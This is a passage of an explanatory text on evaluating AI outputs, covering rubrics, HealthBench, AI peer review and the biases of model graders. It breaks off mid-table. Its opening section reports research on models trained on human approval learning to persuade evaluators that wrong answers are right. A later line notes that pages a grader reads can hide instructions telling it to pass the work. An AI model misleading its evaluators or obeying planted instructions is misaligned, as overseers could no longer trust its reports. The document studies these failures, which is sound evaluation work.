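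When developers train models on human approval, the models can learn to exploit a weakness that evaluators share. Wen and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using a question-answering task and a programming task. Models trained on an imperfect reward got better at persuading evaluators, even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on a reward given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every unit test. These models were correct more often after training, while human approval rose slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong work rose much less than it did under the imperfect reward.

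On the questions, rewarding correctness did not improve the explanations. They were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. A model can therefore win approval for wrong answers or lose it for right ones that it explains badly.

The models in both studies are several generations old, and the size of either effect may be quite different today. But the incentive that Wen and colleagues described remains, because a reward for approval reinforces anything that raises approval, and a more capable model has more ways of raising it. An evaluator can measure the problem on current models by taking answers with known errors, writing a confident and a hesitant version of each, and giving the two versions to different raters. If raters find fewer errors in the confident version, the difference is the effect of tone. The same test works for length, using padded and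 unpadded versions.

### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

Reference labels pose a new problem when the model is better at the subject than the person who wrote them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, each with an answer that nobody could guess. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of them.

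Astra's first score was lower because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The experts corrected them, and Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. Chandra and colleagues don't state how many there were, but on a test of this size each faulty solution lowers the score by two percentage points. Four would have lowered it from 98% to 90%, and readers would have taken the gap for a weakness of the model.

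After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues changed the key to allow the conventions the agents had chosen. The one problem Astra failed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the problem's solution does not strictly follow the terms of the question. The researchers kept it because real data can be imprecise in the same way.

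The corrections were possible because a physicist can redo a calculation. But people notice a faulty solution only when a model's answer differs from it. If Astra had made the same mistake as the expert, nobody would have rechecked the answer. This could happen, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a fair audit would also rework a random sample of the problems where the model's answer matched the expert's. A confident explanation can sway an expert, so it is safer for the expert to redo the calculation before reading the model's version.

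### Reviews of research papers

A review of a research paper has no single right answer to check it against. King and Worthington's (2026) Harvard working paper, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually high-quality human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts well to comment on a draft before its author submits it to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality high or very high.

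A Harvard study compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews in both orders. It chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, its choice changed with the order.

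A model's preference for a model's writing would be weak evidence of quality, because model graders have biases. King and Worthington therefore had three former journal editors judge ten pairs of reviews each without knowing the source, and the editors chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews also kept their advantage among reviews of similar length, and when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the style of an AI. These checks address the influence of length and tone fairly well.

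The comparisons in Dolan (2026), *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, can't establish whether the reviews' criticisms were correct. The editors who judged the reviews had not read the papers, so they could assess only how useful a review seemed, and GPT-5.5 made its main comparison from the two reviews alone. In a later check, GPT-5.5 received the full paper and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

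A separate count of false claims is more informative than any of these preferences. It covered the AI reviews written without tools, and a claim was false if the paper itself contained evidence against it:

| | Assessments of claims | Found false | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviews | 1,039 | 57 | 5.5% |
| Human reviews | 956 | 152 | 15.9% |

On this measure the AI reviews made about a third as many errors, which is harder to explain by a confident tone. But a review can be free of false claims and still make only trivial remarks or miss a fatal flaw in the paper, so the error count is weak evidence of whether either kind of review found the most important problems.

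*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several other doubts that critics have raised: nearly all the papers were quantitative, the editors may not have been specialists in the subjects, and a language model chose the dimensions of the comparison, which nobody checked against those that people would choose. The last objection is serious for the scores on separate qualities, such as methods or framing, but it doesn't affect the count of false claims. Erz still considers language models excellent reviewers and uses them on drafts.

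Other comparisons gave mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated those reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The largest trial was at the AI conference AAAI-26, which added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and organisers, who preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The authors who responded knew their papers far better than the Harvard editors did. But the survey was optional and the AI reviews were labelled, so respondents' opinions of AI could have influenced their answers.

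This is good evidence that a recent model can write comments on a social science draft that experienced people find more useful than an expert's and that contain fewer false statements. King and Worthington did not measure whether the authors' revisions improved their papers, which is the purpose of such comments. They also did not address the decision about what to publish. Turner argues that an accountable person should make that decision, because it depends on what a field ought to read.

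A direct test of the comments would randomly assign each author a human or an AI review. Specialists would then compare each revised paper with its first draft, without knowing which kind of review the author had received. Their verdicts would need the same checks for carelessness and shared bias as any other human judgements.

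## Writing a rubric and setting up a model grader

When there are too many outputs for people to grade, developers often write down what a good rater would look for and have a language model apply it. Doctors could easily disagree about what a criterion like "the medical advice is safe and useful" requires, and a model grader would have to guess. A rubric breaks such a criterion into smaller conditions that leave less open to interpretation.

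### From one vague criterion to a rubric

A chatbot user takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Doctors usually advise against it because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The rubric writer lists what a doctor would want the reply to include and what it must not include.

Each criterion should check one condition. A reply could mention bleeding without advising against ibuprofen, so those need separate criteria. The wording should be specific enough that the grader doesn't have to supply the medical knowledge. For the benchmark *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model writes criteria about patients' records. It is instructed to write that the answer correctly cites creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, rather than that the answer "mentions the creatinine value", which would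 pass a wrong number. For decisions that affect safety, one criterion must check that a dangerous recommendation is absent.

Most of these conditions suit a pass or fail. Clarity comes in degrees, so the author might define three levels: full marks for plain language, half for a few unexplained terms, and none for a reply that most patients couldn't follow. Graders match the exact reference level less often on such scales. In *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software tool for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 artificial chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a pass-or-fail criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria. Its grades on those four were within one level of the reference 85% to 93% of the time, so the lower figures partly reflect the larger number of levels.

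The author then gives each criterion points according to its importance, with negative points for harmful content. Suppose the chatbot replies:

"Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor agrees, because NSAIDs can cause serious bleeding, especially if your INR is high. Paracetamol is usually safer. If you notice unusual bruising, stop the warfarin for a few days."

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Score |
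|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Explains that the combination can cause bleeding | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Suggests a suitable alternative, such as paracetamol | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Names two signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 5 | No | 0 |
| Is clear to someone without medical training | 4 | Half | 2 |
| Tells the user to stop warfarin without asking a doctor | −10 | Yes | −10 |

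*Autorubric* divides the total by the most points a reply could earn, which here is 25:

(8 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 2 − 10) / 25 = 8 / 25 = 32%

Without the penalty, the reply would have scored 72%. A doctor might say it deserves zero, because stopping warfarin can lead to a stroke. The rubric's author can therefore make the last criterion fail the whole reply, like the "blockers" that maintainers chose for FrontierCode. But then one mistake by the grader on that criterion would reduce a good reply's score to zero, so this rule is best kept for faults that are serious and easy to recognise.

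The points are a matter of judgement. One way to test the points is to have doctors rank a few dozen replies by overall quality, then see whether the rubric's scores give roughly the same order.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this method on a large scale. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The physicians wrote the criteria, but models generated most of the conversations (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ClinConsensus*).

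Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The scoring resembles that of the warfarin example, except in how it treats replies with negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench averages the scores of all the conversations, then raises the average to zero if it is negative. *Autorubric* raises each reply's negative score to zero before averaging. If one reply scores 80% and another −40%, the average is 20% under HealthBench's method and 40% under *Autorubric*'s. HealthBench's method therefore keeps more of the penalty for dangerous advice.

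OpenAI tested the grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 grades that physicians had given on 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. It measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. A perfect grader would have a macro-F1 of 1.

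GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. Those scores are far from perfect, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader matched physicians about as well as they matched each other. On another medical benchmark, MedHELM, *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that a panel of models correlated slightly better with clinicians (0.47) than clinicians did with each other (0.43).

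However, the test covered only the consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used a part of HealthBench in which 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation. Those criteria may be easier to grade because they are more specific, or harder because they need more medical knowledge.

In 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. On a subset of hard conversations, GPT-4o scored exactly 0.0%, probably because its penalties outweighed its points and the scoring rule reported negative totals as zero.

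A successor, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026. It has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and it adjusts scores for length so that models gain less from longer answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access. Many of the cases were chosen because they are hard, so a score of 43.7 doesn't mean that physicians give poor advice more than half the time.

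OpenAI also compared responses without adding up points. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians.

### What a sum of conditions leaves out

Adding up points lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. In the warfarin rubric, a reply that explains the bleeding risk and suggests paracetamol, but never advises against ibuprofen, earns the same 8 points for content as one that only advises against it. The total also won't show that an urgent warning comes at the end of a long reply, or that two sentences contradict each other, unless the rubric has a criterion for it.

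*ClinConsensus* tries to limit this by requiring a minimum. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria. A reply that meets fewer than 10 scores zero, and one that meets *s* criteria, with *s* at least 10, scores (*s* − 9) / 21. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9%. Zheng and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that many replies collect scattered points without covering enough. But a gap of this size would appear even if every reply passed the minimum. GPT-5.2 met 15.6 criteria on average, which the formula converts to (15.6 − 9) / 21, or 31%.

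The kinds of criteria that replies met provide better evidence. Across 11 models, replies met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of the case. In one case, every model left out the same tests and treatment steps for a cancer patient with suspected lung inflammation, which an average score would not have shown.

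A full score may not be a sensible target either. When physicians wrote replies to 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that the replies met only 34% of the criteria. A doctor may leave out advice that seems obvious or unnecessary but would earn credit on the rubric. A model that outscores doctors on a rubric may be more thorough without having better judgement. Direct comparisons by physicians, like OpenAI's, help to distinguish thoroughness from judgement.

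### Why rubrics change while people grade

Few people can write a good rubric before seeing any outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners setting up automatic graders for a model that had to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. As they graded outputs, the participants changed their initial criteria, which the researchers call *criteria drift*.

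Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two of them had a criterion that the model should list only proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with a single exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns. Nobody had decided in advance whether the model should list Nike if a tweet contained "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said.

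People need criteria to grade, but they also learn what they care about by grading. The hashtag question is an example of this learning being useful. The change from "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the participants may have lowered their standard to suit what the model usually did. If they then graded a second model by the old standard, the comparison would be unfair.

A sensible procedure is to read a few dozen outputs from several models, revise the rubric, and then stop changing it. Raters should regrade the earlier outputs with the final version and test it on new ones. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever become completely stable, so evaluators should report which version of the rubric produced each published score.

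Models can suggest criteria, but people still need to choose them. In one of Shankar and colleagues' tests on product descriptions, four checks based on criteria people had chosen caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks chosen by an automatic system caught 49%. Both sets failed 39% of the good outputs. Asking a model to clarify a rubric's wording isn't enough either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without any human labels made model graders agree more with one another but no more with people.

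### Setting up the grader

A model grader needs the user's question, the reply, the criterion and instructions on how to format its verdict. The *ClinConsensus* grader returns "true" or "false" with a short reason, so a person can check the verdict later. If the grader's output is unreadable, the criterion counts as unmet.

Sometimes the grader can't determine whether a reply meets a criterion. Suppose the warfarin reply had linked to a leaflet about signs of bleeding that the grader couldn't open. *Autorubric* allows the verdict "cannot assess", but the rubric's writer must decide how to score it. Counting the criterion as unmet leaves the score at 8 / 25 = 32%. Skipping it removes its five points from the maximum and gives 8 / 20 = 40%. A developer should therefore report how often the grader returned that verdict.

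Graded examples in the instructions can show a model where one grade ends and the next begins. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on students' answers to chemistry questions. Five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on 819 verdicts from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong, so the improvement was real but small. Other researchers had reached 86.8% by training an older, much smaller model specifically for this task.

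The choice of grader can matter more. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the same reports from OpenAI's research agent, and the agent scored 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same grader produced them, although both graders ranked the study's three agents in the same order. Graders also have systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers, and no choice of examples is sure to remove them.

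### When the grader has the right answer

Grading is much easier when the grader's instructions include a correct answer. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long data analyses made up of 2,225 questions, each with a reference answer. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only had to check whether the agent's answer matched the reference answer in meaning and in numbers.

Three people then judged 450 of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and agreed with the grader on 419 (93%). The grader was somewhat too lenient, even though it had been given the right answers. Of the 31 disagreements, 22 were wrong answers it had passed and 9 were right answers it had failed. About one in ten of its passes was wrong, compared with one in 25 of its fails.

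A reference answer helps less with the warfarin question, because many replies could be good. A doctor's reply could still show the grader which medical facts are correct, but the instructions would have to allow other wording and other sound advice.

### Checking criteria on agents' work

Agents' work is harder to grade because the evidence for a single criterion may be scattered through a very long record. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 items, each pairing one criterion with a research report or the record of a coding agent's work. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

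The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which a grader can't raise simply by passing everything.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length in tokens (word fragments) | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 94.7% | GPT-5.4, 89.4% |
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 | 51.6% | 61.7% |

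The best graders were about as accurate as people. But the researchers had removed criteria that were subjective or ambiguous, or that lacked the necessary evidence, so this result applies to well-written criteria and not to vague ones like "safe and useful". If a grader is right 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it will still make at least one mistake on 45% of replies that have 11 criteria.

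Graders mainly erred by accepting partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one case, an agent had a secret instruction not to reveal passwords or keys and not to mention the rule itself. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but cited the rule. The criterion was that the agent should not reveal its instructions, but a grader passed the agent because it had kept the key secret.

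Peng and colleagues found that the best models made mostly different mistakes as graders. The errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of only about 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding but too lenient on research, so a developer can't assume that a grader will err in the same direction on a new kind of work.

Peng and colleagues also varied the set-up for six models on a fifth of the items, a sample so small that changes of a few points may be due to chance. Telling the grader to require explicit and complete evidence raised one weaker model's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2. Instructions that work for one grader therefore need to be tested again on another.

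Grading several criteria in one call saves money because the model reads the record only once. This made little difference to accuracy on research reports, but on coding every model did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. *Autorubric* uses a separate call for each criterion by default, partly so that a favourable verdict on one doesn't influence the others. Separate calls are worth the cost for long records. Repeating a call and taking the majority verdict also helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

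### Graders that gather evidence

In their survey of graders that can look for missing evidence, You and colleagues define such a grader as one that carries out checks and uses the results before reaching a verdict. These checks include running the agent's code or looking up a drug interaction, but not asking the same model for five opinions. Running code and searching for information were the most common methods among the 34 tool-using graders they examined closely.

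The simplest designs always run the same check for a given type of task. Others search only when the evidence looks weak, or use each result to decide what to check next. For the warfarin reply, a grader might look up the interaction, find that it is well documented, and then check whether paracetamol is a suitable alternative.

Tools and extra steps don't reliably improve grading on the usual tests. You et al. compared five of these graders with three that reason without tools. On RM-Bench, the best tool-using grader scored 83.7%, but the other four scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three graders without tools (70.4% to 73.9%). On JudgeBench, the best grader of each type scored almost the same, 66.7% with tools and 67.7% without. The graders used different underlying models. Both tests also ask them to choose between two finished answers, where there is often little to look up, so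 the results are weak evidence about cases where the verdict depends on missing evidence.

A grader that gathers evidence can also fail in new ways. It can check the wrong claim, rely on a poor source or misread a test result, and its verdict may then look better supported than it is. A web page or file it reads can contain hidden instructions to pass the work. You et al. recommend limiting what a grader's tools can do and escalating a case when the evidence remains weak.

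## Systematic errors of model graders

Grading more outputs averages out most of a model grader's random errors, but not its systematic ones, such as a preference for long answers.

The first large study of model graders, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), described most of the errors that researchers measure today. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and found that the order of the answers and needless length could change a verdict, and that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple maths questions. They also suspected that graders favoured their own answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adds that graders change their verdict when told that a well-known model wrote an answer, which an evaluator can prevent by removing the names. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that even strong graders, such as Claude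 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them.

### The order of the answers

To measure the effect of answer order, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write two similar answers to each of 80 questions. Each grader chose the better answer, then chose again with the two answers swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text caused the bias, but they didn't test either idea.

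Recent models vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 models the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen almost always gave the same verdict when shown the same pair in the same order again, so repeating a question does not reveal this error. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so these models may do better in normal use.

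A departure near zero can also hide many reversals, because verdicts that favour the first answer cancel out verdicts that favour the second. MiniMax M2.7 departed by only two points in that study. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the same model, on different questions, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed. An evaluator should count the reversals as well.

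Model graders sometimes choose wrongly even when they have the knowledge to choose correctly. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw, and saw each pair in both orders. They often chose the sound design in only one order, usually when it came first. Another model read the explanations for those correct choices and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92% of its explanations. Opus could evidently find the flaw, but it still picked the flawed design when the order was reversed.

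Testing a grader on two identical answers is not enough to rule out bias from the order in which answers appear. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), graders correctly called identical plain answers a tie in either order, but the order affected their judgements once one of the answers included what looked like citations.

The usual remedy is to ask the grader twice, once with the answers in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This prevents order alone from producing a win, but it requires two calls and the evaluator may learn little from them. When *WARP* (2026) applied this rule to three graders, between 46% and 71% of their comparisons ended in ties. Showing each pair once in a random order requires only one call and keeps order from favouring either model over many comparisons, although individual verdicts can still be wrong.

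Other remedies work less well. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples of good judgements, which raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They warned that a more consistent grader isn't necessarily more accurate. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) replaced the grader with 52 small programs written by a model. Order doesn't affect these programs, but across four kinds of bias their verdicts were still consistent only 64% of the time.

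### Length and polish

Zheng and colleagues tested whether model graders prefer longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, reworded each list, and added the reworded copy above the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 models (below 0.011). They measured this on ordinary answers, where extra length may come with extra substance, so the result is weaker evidence than a padding test would give. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added meaningless padding. Its measure of bias towards length was 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which is much lower but still a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026)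 found that the effect differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's grader may not suit another's.

Graders favor long answers partly because they usually contain more information, according to a 2024 analysis described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). This preference is hard to detect because it is often sensible. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied graders of answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the graders were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that 32% to half, the graders' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. They had seemed competent largely because the more informative answer was usually correct.

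One remedy is to compare answers of similar length, as the 2024 analysis did. Length then can't decide the result, but the comparison will miss a real fault if one model habitually rambles. A rubric can include a separate criterion for unnecessary material. Evaluators can also repeat the padding test on a few dozen answers to see how much their grader reacts to length.

### The grader's own answers

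A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes it difficult to show that a grader unfairly favours its own work. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. They considered the data too limited to prove a bias.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two others, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answer with equal ones, judging each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded how often it chose its own answer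 both times.

That share means little on its own, because some models change their minds more than others when the order changes. So each model also judged equal pairs written entirely by other models, with one answer in each pair designated in advance as the target. The share of pairs in which the model chose the target both times serves as a baseline, and self-preference is the difference between the two shares:

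| Grader | Chose its own answer | Chose the target (baseline) | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Six of the 13 models that could pick out a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time still favoured their own answers by more than eight points.

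The method depends on two models' judgements of which answers are equally good. When three experts grouped answers by quality, their groupings matched the models' on 79.8% of pairs, which is fairly good given that the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for a style, but it probably doesn't remove all of them. A grader that favours bullet points and always uses them will still favour its own answers, because the target answers come from many models and the preference helps a target about as often as it hurts one. The experiment therefore shows that many models favour or disfavour their own answers, but not that they recognise those answers as their own.

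To reduce graders' bias towards their own answers, Yang and colleagues made the grader choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had strongly favoured their own answers. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat, so it averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking the grader to explain its reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

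It is simpler not to let a model grade its own answers. A related model may also be biased. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of graders that handle images, found that models built on Alibaba's Qwen tended to favour one another's outputs. The safest choice is a grader unrelated to any of the models being compared.

### Reluctance to fail an answer

Graders that judge one output at a time can be too generous. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), using 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote comments to help the students fix their programs, and the same 14 then graded all the comments as valid or invalid. Experts had labelled the comments of six of the models. Jain and colleagues added five of these six labelled sets, which took about 200 hours to label.

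Most of the graders accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

The problem is hard to see in ordinary accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A grader that accepts 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is right 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepts everything.

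Jain and colleagues did not establish why the graders were so lenient. They point out that a comment can identify the right bug but suggest the wrong fix, so a grader has to check both. The comment study included no models newer than mid-2025, and not all later models are lenient. GPT-5.4 was too strict in Peng and colleagues' tests on coding.

Jain and colleagues first tried combining the 14 graders' verdicts. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most of the graders were lenient on the same ones. They then tried a *minority veto*, in which a comment fails if at least four graders reject it. The veto caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments. It also gave more accurate estimates of how often each model's comments were valid. Its largest error across the six labelled models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote and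 17.6 for the worst single grader.

Still, the veto missed more than two thirds of the invalid comments. Letting a single grader veto a comment would not solve this. About a quarter of the invalid comments had the approval of all 14 graders, so they would still pass. Only about 58% of the valid comments had unanimous approval, so many valid comments would be rejected.

The second remedy, a regression, leaves the verdicts alone and corrects the overall score. If *g* is the share of a model's comments that are valid, *s* the share of valid comments that a grader accepts and *c* the share of invalid ones that it catches, then

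share accepted = g × s + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

For a grader that accepts 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones, this gives 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 94.4%, about two points above the true 92.5%. With 14 graders and 14 models, there are 196 such equations and only 42 unknown values. A computer searches for the values that fit the equations best, and human labels for some of the models help keep the estimates from reproducing the graders' bias towards accepting comments.

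Without any of those labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, the regression matched the best veto, and with labels for five, its error fell to 1.2 points. This comparison slightly favours the regression, because the 1.2 is an average over six tests, each on the one model not used for correction, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The regression also assumes that a grader is equally lenient towards every model's comments. It corrects only the total, so a student would still receive the bad comments.

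### Marks that bunch in the middle

A cautious grader can avoid giving high and low marks on a scale. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report by researchers at several British universities, measured this on students' work. The results may not carry over fully to grading AI output, but real examination marks are a valuable comparison. The researchers collected 761 psychology essays from 125 students at three universities and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them from 0 to 100. They then combined the three marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

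| University | Same degree class as the examiners | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation with the examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

All three models marked strong essays down and weak essays up. Essays that examiners had given 75 lost several marks on average, and those given 50 gained several. Part of this shift would also occur with a second human examiner, because an unusually high mark is often partly due to a generous first examiner. But a second examiner's marks should be about as widely spread as the first's, whereas the models' marks had only 47% to 82% of the examiners' spread, depending on the model and university.

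The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary or more complex sentences. These effects were small, but the same features made almost no difference to the examiners' marks. Vocabulary was the strongest influence on the combined mark.

OpRaise tried 27 versions of the instructions for each model, some of which included the full marking scheme, the expected distribution of marks and a warning about bunching. None of them stopped the bunching, and combining the three models didn't either, because they all bunched their marks in the same way. An evaluator could use a formula to stretch the marks until their spread matched the examiners'. That would help with the very good and very bad essays, but it can't correct the models' ranking of the essays, which at Manchester Metropolitan only loosely matched the examiners'.

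An earlier study by Smith, Shore and Francis found the same pattern when two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports that weak essays gained marks and strong ones lost them, with a difference of 40 marks out of 100 in one case.

### Questions the grader cannot answer

A grader that can't solve a problem has little basis for judging someone else's solution. Even if it can, a wrong answer may mislead it. Zheng and colleagues gave an example where GPT-4 solved an elementary maths problem when asked directly, but misjudged two other models' answers to it.

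GPT-4 then judged answers to ten maths questions in both orders, for 20 trials. It called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of them. The failures fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and to 3 when it had a reference solution. The sample was tiny and GPT-4 is now an old model, but providing a reference solution makes sense, because comparing an answer with a solution is easier than solving the problem.

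Recent models are much better at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues tested their graders on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer experts preferred, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct:

| Grader | Agreement with preferences (MT-Bench) | Agreement on correctness (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
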